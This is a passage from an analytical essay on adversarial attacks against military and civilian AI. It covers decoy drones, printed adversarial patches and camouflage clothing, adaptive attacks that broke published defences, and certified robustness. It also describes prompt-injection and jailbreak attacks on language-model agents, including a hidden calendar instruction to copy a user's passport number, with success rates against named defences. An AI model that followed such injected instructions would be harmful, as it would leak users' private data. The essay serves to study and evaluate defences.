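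- In April 2026 it launched 6,583, of which Ukraine identified 4,335 as strike drones, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. That leaves 34 percent.

Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* prices a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000. In an attack with 60 Shaheds and 40 Gerberas, the decoys are 40 percent of the targets but about 3 percent of the cost. Maurin puts a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. If each interceptor costs $500,000, the defender would spend $20 million to fire one at each of the 40 decoys, which cost Russia about $100,000 in total.

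Ukraine developed cheaper interceptors in response. The Sting, an interceptor drone, costs about $2,500, so 40 of them cost $100,000, roughly the same as the decoys. This removed most of Russia's financial advantage without making any classifier harder to fool. Cheap ammunition is thus an alternative to robustness, as are human checks and quick retraining. However, a crew cannot chase a Shahed while it is chasing a foam decoy.

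Russia has since made both responses less useful. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May 2026. Russia then raised its launches of jet-powered drones from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine intercepted fell. Ukraine now needs new interceptors for the jet-powered drones. Russia has also armed the Gerbera decoy. The Gerbera-2 carries a 25-kilogram warhead and has a range of 1,200 kilometres, according to a Ukrainian military intelligence analysis reported in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026). Crews may no longer be able to safely ignore a drone, even when their software correctly identifies it as a Gerbera.

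It is uncertain how much the decoys help Russian attacks get through. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* estimates that hits rose from 2–3 percent of all launches in January and February to about 17 percent in December, or 28 percent counting only strike drones. The December figures imply that about 39 percent of the drones were decoys, a smaller share than in February. Because the hit rate rose while the share of decoys fell, something else, perhaps better drones or larger attacks, probably explains much of the increase.

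It is also uncertain whether the decoys have deceived any AI. The lens changes the radar echo, which may mislead a human operator, a conventional program or a learned classifier, and the published figures do not separate these cases. Maurin has a commercial reason to claim more, because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. Yet he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He thinks that a new false signature might deceive a classifier at first, but that a system trained on confirmed examples would learn to recognise it.

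### Ordinary deception and machine-learning attacks

Nearly all publicly documented wartime exploitation uses decoys, false signals and false messages that would also mislead a person or a conventional radar. The tyres on Russian bombers come closest to an exception, since Russia apparently meant them to confuse image-matching software, but their effect is unknown. Attacks that exploit the mathematics of a trained model are well documented in laboratories but much less so in war. Even DARPA's description of SABER, its programme on securing battlefield AI, refers to the "theoretical risks" of data poisoning (reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, 2025).

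The public record probably understates how common machine-learning attacks are. A successful data poisoning leaves no wreckage to photograph, as a crashed Gerbera drone does, and an army that discovered one would have good reason to keep quiet. These attacks could also become more common relative to low-cost tricks as software does more of the target recognition and gets better at detecting those tricks.

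For now, enemies mostly challenge a system's ability to cope with unfamiliar objects and false reports. Training a model to withstand tiny, carefully computed changes to an image would do little against a foam drone with a radar lens. An army might reasonably buy a second type of sensor or a cheaper interceptor before a more robust model.

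## Do laboratory attacks on image recognition work outdoors?

An adversarial patch is a pattern that a computer adjusts over thousands of rounds until it makes an image-recognition model fail. The earliest attacks of this kind slightly changed every pixel of an image. A patch changes only one area but can change it completely, so an attacker can print it and lay it on a car roof without access to the enemy's computers.

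Most of the experiments below attack object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they find. A detector gives each possible box an objectness score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object. It reports the boxes that score above a threshold, such as 0.5. To hide a car, a patch has to bring the car's score below the threshold.

### From the screen to the camera

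In a digital test, researchers paste the adversarial pattern directly into the image files. With a real patch, printing, sunlight and distance degrade the pattern before it reaches the model. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured several of these effects separately in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*.

Researchers printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the printed colours were on average 46 percent less vivid than the colours specified. Limiting patches to printable colours did not consistently make them less effective. Compared with patches that used a brighter palette, they did better against three of the eleven models tested, worse against three, and about the same against the other five.

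Distance weakens the attack more, because from 40 metres up, a square patch two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across in the simulated camera's image, and the finer parts of the pattern blur together. The roof under the patch also looks narrower from the side. The table gives the share of cases in which one simulated patch made a model miss a vehicle it would otherwise have found.

| Condition | Most favourable to the attacker | Least favourable |
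|---|---|---|
| Height, looking almost straight down | 69 percent at 19–30 metres | 4 percent at 50–63 metres |
| Angle from the vertical | 29 percent within 10 degrees | 0 percent beyond 60 degrees |
| Time of day | 17 percent in the morning | 11 percent in the evening |

These rates come from tests on only three vehicles in clear weather. The distances depend on the camera, which resembles the one on a small commercial drone. A sharper camera would record more of a patch's pattern from the same height, so an army that upgrades its sensors may make some patches work from further away.

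### Cars filmed from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, got printed patches to work on real cars. They put about a square metre of printed paper on the roof or laid printed strips on the ground around the car. They then filmed a street from a tenth floor and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector, with complete knowledge of how it worked.

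The measure of the patch's effect is the car's average objectness score with the patch divided by its average score without it. A ratio of 1 means the patch did nothing. For roof patches in the street, the ratio was between 0.197 and 0.343. A car that normally scores 0.9 would average between 0.18 and 0.31 at those ratios, well below a threshold of 0.5. In the car park, the ratios for three cars were 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746. At 0.746, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still average 0.67, so the detector would usually report it.

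In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used the same type of detector and again gave the attacker full knowledge of it. The strips around the car worked best in digital tests, cutting objectness scores by an average of 85.51 percent, against 72.59 percent for the roof patch. In physical tests, the roof patch worked better than the strips. For two cars parked in the sun, it gave ratios of 0.251 and 0.285, against 0.429 and 0.748 for the strips, where a lower ratio means a stronger attack. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof patch stays in view and moves with the car, while the strips work only if they are in the right position relative to it.

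The table of physical results in their paper cites Du and colleagues and repeats all eleven ratios from the 2021 experiment, so the paper does not independently confirm it. The evidence for the reversal is therefore two like-for-like comparisons from a single physical experiment with three cars.

The reversal also depends on how one measures success. Woo and Lee report a second digital measure, mean average precision, which scores how well a detector finds and locates objects. The detector scored 56.22 percent without a patch, 7.46 percent with the strips and 5.98 percent with the roof patch, so by this measure the roof patch was already slightly more effective in the digital test. A tester who relied on either measure alone could rank the two attacks wrongly.

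A larger problem is that much of the effect may not depend on the optimised pattern. When Woo and Lee put a random pattern on the roof instead, the detector's score still fell from 56.22 to 20.01 percent. Nearly three quarters of the drop caused by the optimised pattern therefore came from having any patterned sheet on the roof. Du and colleagues tested random roof patterns only digitally, where they lowered objectness by 29 percent in the street and 51 percent in the car park. Their printed roof patches had a much stronger effect than that in the street, so the optimised pattern probably mattered there, but two of the three car park results are no stronger than a random pattern might have produced.

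Patterns beside a target may still be more effective than the results with the strips suggest. *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that patterns placed around an uncovered target fooled aerial detectors in real scenes, and that patterns made to fool one detector also worked well against others.

### Two tests in which the patches failed

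Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at RAND, ran a harder test in the California desert for *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). They put printed patches on a Jeep's roof or on the ground along its route and filmed it by drone, mostly from about 120 metres. In earlier digital tests, one patch had cut a detector's score from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71. In the desert footage, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

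The researchers then looked for the cause. The patches still produced false detections in close-up phone photographs, so printing had not ruined them. Digital copies pasted into the desert images also worked, so the landscape was not the cause either. The most likely explanation is that the printed patches were too small. The researchers had developed one of them on satellite pictures in which it would have covered 48 metres of ground, then printed it 1.2 metres wide. In a digital check, shrinking that kind of patch by about a tenth removed its effect.

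The desert test is therefore good evidence that patches are fragile, but weaker evidence about what a careful attacker could do. Hartnett and colleagues had little computing power, and some of their detectors were poor to begin with. They suspect that even a much better-funded team would struggle to make a patch that works in a wide range of outdoor conditions, but they call this conjecture.

Du and colleagues developed their patches on photographs of the same street and car park, taken from the same heights as the later test, which helps explain their success. Tailoring the patches also helped in a simulation by Shrestha and colleagues. Printable patches fitted to individual images defeated the model in all 24 images they tried, while a single printable patch meant for every vehicle and viewpoint succeeded in 42 percent of the same images. An army hiding a parked lorry may know the lorry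 and the ground well, but it usually doesn't know where the next drone will fly or which model will process the pictures.

Shrestha and colleagues scored their patches under 13 simulated conditions before carrying out a physical test. Ten of the conditions each used a different model, and the other three used an eleventh model that finds objects from a written description, with a different description each time. In every condition they compared the optimised patch with a control, an ordinary cargo marking of the same size in the same place. Against the four object detectors, the optimised patches caused failures in 3 to 7 percent of cases, compared with 1 to 5 percent for the control. The largest difference was 2.6 percentage points. Models that outline a vehicle pixel by pixel were sometimes much more vulnerable. The patch outperformed the control by 60 points against one of them, although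 that model found only 27 percent of the vehicles even without a patch.

For the physical test they put printed patches on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from scaled-down distances, indoors and on a driveway. In 21 pairs of photographs, with and without the patch, the detector found the vehicle every time. To see how much this rules out, suppose the patch really works with probability p. The chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)^21, which drops to 5 percent when

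p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The test therefore rules out a success rate above 13.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, but not the simulated rate of 12.1 percent that Shrestha and colleagues give for near-overhead views. At that rate, 21 straight failures would happen about one time in 15.

Even the 13.3 percent limit is probably too optimistic for the defender, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 35 percent. The simulated patch had also fooled this detector only about 5 percent of the time, so 21 real photographs could easily have contained no success even if printing did not weaken the patch. The one physical success came in a close-up that Shrestha and colleagues left out of the calculation because it was taken from nearer than the simulated range. They say nobody should cite their limit as applying to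 full-size vehicles outdoors, and they estimate that a proper test would need on the order of a hundred pairs.

They cite earlier work by Hartnett and colleagues and by Woo and Lee as two independent studies that support the same conclusion. But Woo and Lee's physical figures come from the 2021 experiment, in which the patches worked, so of the two, only the desert test supports a null result.

### Clothing at close range

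The strongest physical results of 2026 concern people. Wang, Long and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, made a shirt and trousers in an optimised camouflage pattern (*AdvTiles*, 2026). In physical tests, a person wearing the clothes evaded the detector more than 90 percent of the time from most angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The car experiments lacked this kind of comparison.

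Covering the whole body seems to be important. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tested smaller patches on real people and life-size cardboard figures 2 to 9 metres from the camera. The patches generally weakened with distance, though there were some large, unexplained exceptions, and in the tests on people they mostly failed once the wearer turned or moved to one side. The researchers also physically tested the patches against detectors other than the one they were made for, and describe the results as "not good enough to be reported", although the same patches had worked well against some of those detectors in digital tests.

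Even full clothing quickly loses its advantage with distance. In Wang and colleagues' digital tests, its success rate fell from 95.9 percent at 3 metres to 60.8 percent at 9 metres. The rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8 to 32.2 percent over the same range, because distant people are harder to detect anyway. The optimised pattern's advantage over random camouflage therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. Most surveillance drones stay much further away than 9 metres, though a small attack drone must eventually come close.

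A pattern may also lose its effect in the field. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, describes clothing patterns that look like conventional military camouflage. In digital tests, one of them lowered a detector's average precision to 0.26, from 0.70 with a random pattern in the same colours. Replacing the colours while keeping the shapes removed most of the effect. If fading or mud changes the colours enough, a uniform could lose its protection without the wearer noticing, but nobody has yet tested these patterns on real cloth.

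### If crude tricks are the greater threat

Hartnett and colleagues sensibly propose that any attack of this kind should have to do better than simpler ways of getting the same result. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a plastic sheet. Zhang and colleagues favoured ordinary concealment for similar reasons in their RAND report, but Zhang and Hartnett worked on both studies, so the conclusions are not independent. The 2026 experiments do little to change the case for ordinary concealment of vehicles seen from well above, but they weaken it for people within a few metres of a camera. An army that already prints camouflage cloth could also change the pattern at little extra cost.

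The controls are another reason to take crude tricks seriously. The plain cargo marking that Shrestha and colleagues used defeated the model guided by written descriptions in about a third of cases, and applying it requires no knowledge of the model. The tyres on Russian bombers may work in a similar way, if they work at all. Decoy drones can make a defender waste an interceptor even when no model makes a mistake.

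This does not undermine the second step of the argument that enemies make AI safer, because opponents can still cause failures, but it does change what armed forces would sensibly buy. A buyer worried about tyres, nets and wooden launchers gets more from varied training pictures than from the resistance to optimised patterns that much academic research measures.

Distance further weakens the incentive to pay for a model that resists optimised patterns, because an army whose drones watch from high up already has some protection from them. Since this protection comes from the distance, the model is still brittle and may fail when the army mounts the same software on a low-flying drone or fits a sharper camera.

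Crude deception might still improve models more broadly than optimised patterns would. A model that can recognise a half-covered lorry should also cope better with one that is muddy or parked under trees. This is closer to natural robustness, and some of it could reduce mistakes that no enemy planned. How much depends on what the decoys imitate. Training on fake missile launchers teaches a model to tell them from real ones, but gives it little practice in telling a military lorry from a civilian one.

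## Can a defender build AI that an adapting attacker cannot fool?

An army that trains its models on half-covered lorries and fake launchers has prepared for the tricks it knows about. The enemy can then find out what still works and use that instead. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat, and such attacks have beaten most of the defences researchers have proposed.

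Moving second helps the attacker because the defender has more to prove. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Even a small picture can be altered in too many ways to test them all. A photograph in the CIFAR-10 collection consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). If the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8 levels out of 255, each can take up to 17 values, so the photograph has up to 17^3072 permitted versions, a number with more than 3,700 digits. The photograph counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels every version correctly.

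### Training against attacks

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model throughout its training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a contest:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ is the model's adjustable weights. The attacker's change to the picture is δ, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the inner part (max), the attacker looks for the permitted change that does the most damage. In the outer part (min), the defender looks for weights that keep that damage small.

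For CIFAR-10, one training step went roughly as follows.

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and add a random permitted change to each.
2. For every pixel value, calculate whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it 2 levels in that direction. If it is now more than 8 levels from the original, bring it back to the limit. A value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108.
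3. Repeat until each picture has had seven such moves.
4. Keep the correct labels, calculate the loss on the altered pictures, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.

*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) writes the last step as θ ← θ − η × (average gradient of the loss), where η is a small step size and the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary training needs only this step, so adding seven rounds of attack makes each update take about eight times as much computation.

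The resulting network labelled 87.3 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, somewhat fewer than the same network with ordinary training. It got 56.1 percent right under a one-move attack, 50.0 percent under seven moves, and 45.8 percent under twenty. A better attack might lower that further, so 45.8 percent is an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy. The attack used in training also has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks only on one-move attacks with a large permitted change, the networks learned to resist those attacks but had no resistance to attacks with more moves.

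Athalye and colleagues note that a model trained against one kind of small change gains only limited resistance to other kinds.

### Defences that only looked strong

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven worked by making the gradient unusable, and attackers need the gradient to work out which way to change each pixel. For example, a defence might clean every picture before classifying it, using a step for which nobody can calculate a gradient. The usual attack then fails, although pictures that fool the model still exist. The researchers ran the cleaning step as normal but calculated the gradient as if the step did nothing, which is nearly true because a cleaned picture looks much like the original. With this and similar methods, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Adversarial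 training did not depend on an unusable gradient, and the network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way was still 47 percent accurate under attack.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 of these defences and defeated them all, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a model with no added defence. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. The defenders had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one.

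It now looks possible to automate some of this work, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) described a tool that assembles attacks from reusable parts. For 10 of the 24 defences tested, it found between 3 and 51 percent more successful attacks than the best standard test. Automation helps defenders check their own work, but it also makes attacks easier for everyone else.

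### Language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise on 12 defences for language models. Some of the defences target prompt injection through documents. Others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its own rules. The researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four kinds of attacker:

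- a program that follows gradients to choose words;
- a language model that learns by trial and error from the defended system's responses;
- a search program in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts over and over;
- people, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

For most of the defences, the success rate of the attacks exceeded 90 percent. Most of the developers had reported rates near zero.

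The table shows results from a test in which an AI agent handles emails, messages and travel bookings that may contain hidden instructions. The second row is for a specially trained version of Meta's Llama 3.3, and the other rows are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Success of a fixed, known attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 percent | 100 percent |
| Training on known attacks (MetaSecAlign) | 5 percent | 96 percent |
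| Repeating the user's request after the outside text (Prompt Sandwiching) | 21 percent | 95 percent |
| A second run that checks for suspicious actions (MELON) | 0 percent | 89 percent |
| A separate filter (PIGuard) | 0 percent | 71 percent |

A military buyer who looked only at the fixed attack would think MELON had solved the problem. The filter resisted best, but the agent completed 39 percent of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74 percent without it. People and the search program both attempted 29 combinations of model, defence and task. The search program succeeded in 69 percent of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one.

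Google's work on Gemini shows how a defence can look better than it is, even to its builders. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes training Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. In one test, a user asks the model to summarise a calendar invitation that contains a hidden instruction to copy the user's passport number into the calendar entry. Across a large set of such tests, attacks written for the previous model, Gemini 2.0, succeeded 92 percent of the time against that model and 18 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5.

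The researchers then developed new attacks on Gemini 2.5 itself. The best one succeeded in 94.6 percent of the calendar cases, compared with 100 percent for Gemini 2.0, and in 53.6 percent of cases in a similar email test, down from 99.8 percent. The training had covered the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain some of the difference between the two tests. The training did stop one method, which adds random-looking text to the message and had worked in 98.6 percent of calendar cases on Gemini 2.0. But the best attack on Gemini 2.5 took about 2,160 queries to develop in each test, fewer than the same method had needed against Gemini 2.0.

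A second layer helped much more. When Shi and colleagues followed the outside text with a warning not to reveal private information, the attack success rate in the calendar test fell to 6.2 percent. The warning alone had held it to 10.8 percent on the older model. A rule this strict would also block tasks in which the user wants to share something private.

These rates are for models from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concluded that there was still no defence for systems that handle both pictures and text that combined scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

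### Proof instead of testing

One way out of the cycle is to prove that no attack within stated limits can work. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives such a proof for a method that makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and takes the most common answer. If an attacker changes the picture slightly, the new range of likely noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so most of the answers cannot change.

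Let σ be the strength of the noise, pA the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and pB the share that get the runner-up. The winning label cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, it gives 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. The distance between the original and altered images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel value from black to white, or to change 1,000 of them by 8 levels out of 255.

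On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49 percent of test pictures at a distance of 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0 and 12 percent at 3.0. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) reports that they used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate. At 1,000 classifications a second, one picture would take 100 seconds, which is far too slow for a missile seeker. A laboratory could do the work in advance, but the certificates would cover only the pictures it tested.

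A certificate would not protect against tyres either. If the tyres changed 900 pixel values by 100 levels each, the distance from the original image would be √900 × 100/255, or about 11.8, which is about ten times the certified 1.16.

A decoy is a different problem because a wooden launcher produces its own picture rather than an altered picture of something else. The theorem guarantees only that the label of that picture will stay the same under small changes, which is less than a commander might assume. If the model classifies the wooden launcher as real, the guarantee applies to that mistake too. Attackers can also exploit this gap deliberately without violating the theorem. *Advances in Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision* (2021) lists an attack on certified defences called the Shadow Attack, which makes natural-looking changes larger than the certified distance so that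 a wrong answer can receive its own certificate.

### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

Perhaps a system that is good enough at its task stops having such faults. The board game Go is a favourable test of this idea because the best programs far surpass any human, an opponent can only place stones or pass, and the programs train against an opponent by playing themselves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The attacker could run KataGo's network without limit, and training it took 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it loses to human amateurs. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning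 above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour, the attacker still won 72 percent of games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 percent of games without computer help.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. After five months, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games even when KataGo searched deeply. The extra training took about 1,155 processor-days, or just over a day on 1,000 processors.

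Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to fix the fault. They first tested newer versions of KataGo, which had more of the special training, and found new attacks that beat them. One of these attacks did not use rings and instead tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason. Next they ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender trained against them. The final defender usually beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defender, won 81 percent of games against it. They also tried a different type of neural network, but ring attacks beat that too. More search did make attacks less successful, and attackers needed more computing to train.

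A human teacher can explain to a beginner in a few minutes how to avoid losing a ring of stones in Go. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the AI's fault comes from self-play, because a copy of itself has the same habits and rarely explores positions that both sides misjudge. This counts against the hope that competition alone makes AI robust. A wartime enemy is not a copy, so it may well find faults that self-play hides, but the defender learns of them by suffering losses.

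### What changes in war

The attackers in these experiments could practise many times on the system or a copy of it, and the system did not change while they worked. An enemy in wartime may have neither advantage.

Keeping a model secret from the enemy seems to help more when the model already has some robustness. When Mądry and colleagues developed attacks using their network itself, it labelled 45.8 percent of pictures correctly. It labelled 64.2 percent correctly when the attacks were developed on a separately trained copy, and about 86 percent, almost as many as with no attack, when they were developed on an ordinary network. In the RAND experiment, where the classifier was undefended, secrecy helped very little.

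Military models also don't always stay secret. An enemy that recovers a drone that landed intact may find the model on board, and if an agent is built on a commercial language model, the enemy can pay to use a closely related one.

The number of tries matters just as much. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search program typically needed between 13 and 110 attempts to succeed once, depending on the model and defence, and it sometimes failed within its limit of 800. Individual human attempts rarely worked. In one of the contest's tasks, 1.1 percent of submissions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 with the MELON defence. If each try independently has that chance, an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at least once about two thirds of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so that figure is probably too low for a skilled team.

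The number of tries an enemy gets depends on the system. Hostile documents cost almost nothing, and Russia sends thousands of drones a month, each of which can test a defence. A crew laying tyres on a bomber may never learn whether a missile missed because of them. Some defences aim to reduce what an enemy learns from each try. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that distorts the confidence scores a model returns, without changing its top answer, so that an attacker needs more queries. This suits an online service but not a missile seeker, which sends the enemy no scores.

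Using a trick may also reveal it. Anyone with satellite pictures could see the tyres at Engels-2, and a defender who knows a trick can train against it. The drop from 92 to 18 percent on Gemini shows how quickly a known attack can become less effective. An enemy with a good method therefore has a reason to save it for an important day, so a period without attacks is weak evidence that a system can resist them.

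Defenders can also combine sensors, though the benefit depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose any trick fools a camera 60 percent of the time and, independently, a radar 50 percent of the time.

| Rule | A decoy passes as a target | A real target escapes notice |
|---|---|---|
| Report a target only if both sensors detect one | 30 percent | 80 percent |
| Report a target if either sensor detects one | 80 percent | 30 percent |

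Requiring two sensors to agree protects against decoys but makes hiding easier. If the enemy knows the rule, it can choose whichever trick the rule handles badly. It can also design a decoy to fool both sensors, so that their errors are no longer independent. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues' attacks on language models got past several filters at once. Disagreement between sensors is still a useful warning if someone has time to look into it.

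Most importantly, a wartime defender can change its defence after an attack. Researchers test a fixed defence against an attacker who can adapt to it, but in war both sides keep adapting, as they did with radar in the Second World War. The Go case is discouraging for defenders trying to keep up, since an attacker with enough processors could undo five months of defensive training in a day. An enemy that must wait weeks to learn whether a trick worked would adapt much more slowly.

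### Making attacks expensive

No permitted change could fool a perfectly robust system. Shi and colleagues do not expect training to produce one, and argue for several layers of defence to raise the attacker's costs. Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. The lower standard can be enough for a military buyer, because a defence that meets it may still deter the attack.

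Whether this defense is enough depends on what the enemy needs. Suppose an enemy sends the same hidden instruction to 100 headquarters that use the defended model, and each attempt has the 6.2 percent chance of success that Google reached with two layers of defense. An enemy that needs a leak from one particular headquarters will fail about 94 percent of the time, but an enemy that can use a leak from any of them will succeed more than 99 percent of the time if the outcomes are independent.

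For the most valuable targets, an enemy may devote almost unlimited resources to an attack, so a defender does better to remove the opportunity for one. Nasr and colleagues left one family of defences out of their tests because its design would have made the attacks fail in most cases. With these defences, the agent fixes its sequence of actions before it reads any outside text, so a captured document cannot make it send a file that was not in the plan. The method suits only tasks whose steps are predictable, and a false document can still make the agent's summary wrong.

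## Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training made Mądry and colleagues' network somewhat worse at labelling ordinary pictures, and later researchers have seen the same loss in nearly every robust model. If the loss comes from today's training methods, research could remove it, but if it is unavoidable, an army that makes its models robust will always give up some everyday performance.

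### A task with an unavoidable tradeoff

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no amount of data or computing power helps. A classifier must work out a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has two kinds of evidence:

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each a random number from a bell curve centred on η × y, with a standard deviation of 1.

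Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51 percent of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9 percent of the time because the random errors mostly cancel. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can move every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is always +1 or −1. But the attacker can shift the centre of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 when y is +1 (and the reverse when y is −1), so their average has the wrong sign 99.9 percent of the time.

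Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19 percent. The reasoning, for 100 typical cases, is as follows.

1. In 5 of the 100 unattacked cases, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak ones point to the right label. A classifier that makes at most one mistake in 100 must get at least 4 of these 5 right. When the evidence conflicts, it must therefore side with the weak features at least 80 percent of the time.
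2. The attacker reverses the weak features. In the 95 cases where the strong feature is right, the evidence now conflicts in the same way. The classifier cannot tell these cases from the earlier ones, so it again sides with the weak features at least 80 percent of the time, and is wrong.
3. It gets at most 20 percent of the 95 right, which is 19.
4. In the other 5 cases, all the evidence now points to the wrong label. A classifier that made its one permitted mistake in step 1 gets all 5 wrong.

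At 96 percent clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76 percent. A classifier that ignores the weak features is right 95 percent of the time, with or without an attack. In this task, gaining the last four points of clean accuracy lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 76 points.

The result from Tsipras and colleagues depends on two assumptions. The first is that nothing in the data is both fully reliable and hard to change, which in effect assumes that no accurate and robust classifier exists. The second is that the attacker can move the weak features far enough to reverse them. An attacker who could move them only half as far could make them useless but not misleading.

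*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker does not always produce proper adversarial examples. In its example, the strong feature already points to the wrong label and the attacker makes the weak one do the same, so even an ideal classifier would be wrong. The objection matters less in war, because labelling a tank as a lorry is still a mistake even if it looks like a lorry to every sensor.

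Tsipras and colleagues also measured the loss on real photographs. Their ordinary network labelled 92.2 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but 1 percent or fewer under any of the attacks below. Adversarial training gave these results:

| Permitted change to each pixel value (out of 255) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 89.6 percent | 69.9 percent |
| 4 levels | 86.5 percent | 57.8 percent |
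| 8 levels | 79.6 percent | 41.9 percent |

Adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when training pictures were scarce, mainly on handwritten digits. Armies often have few pictures of an enemy's newest equipment, so they might lose less accuracy than these figures suggest, though the effect was weaker on photographs.

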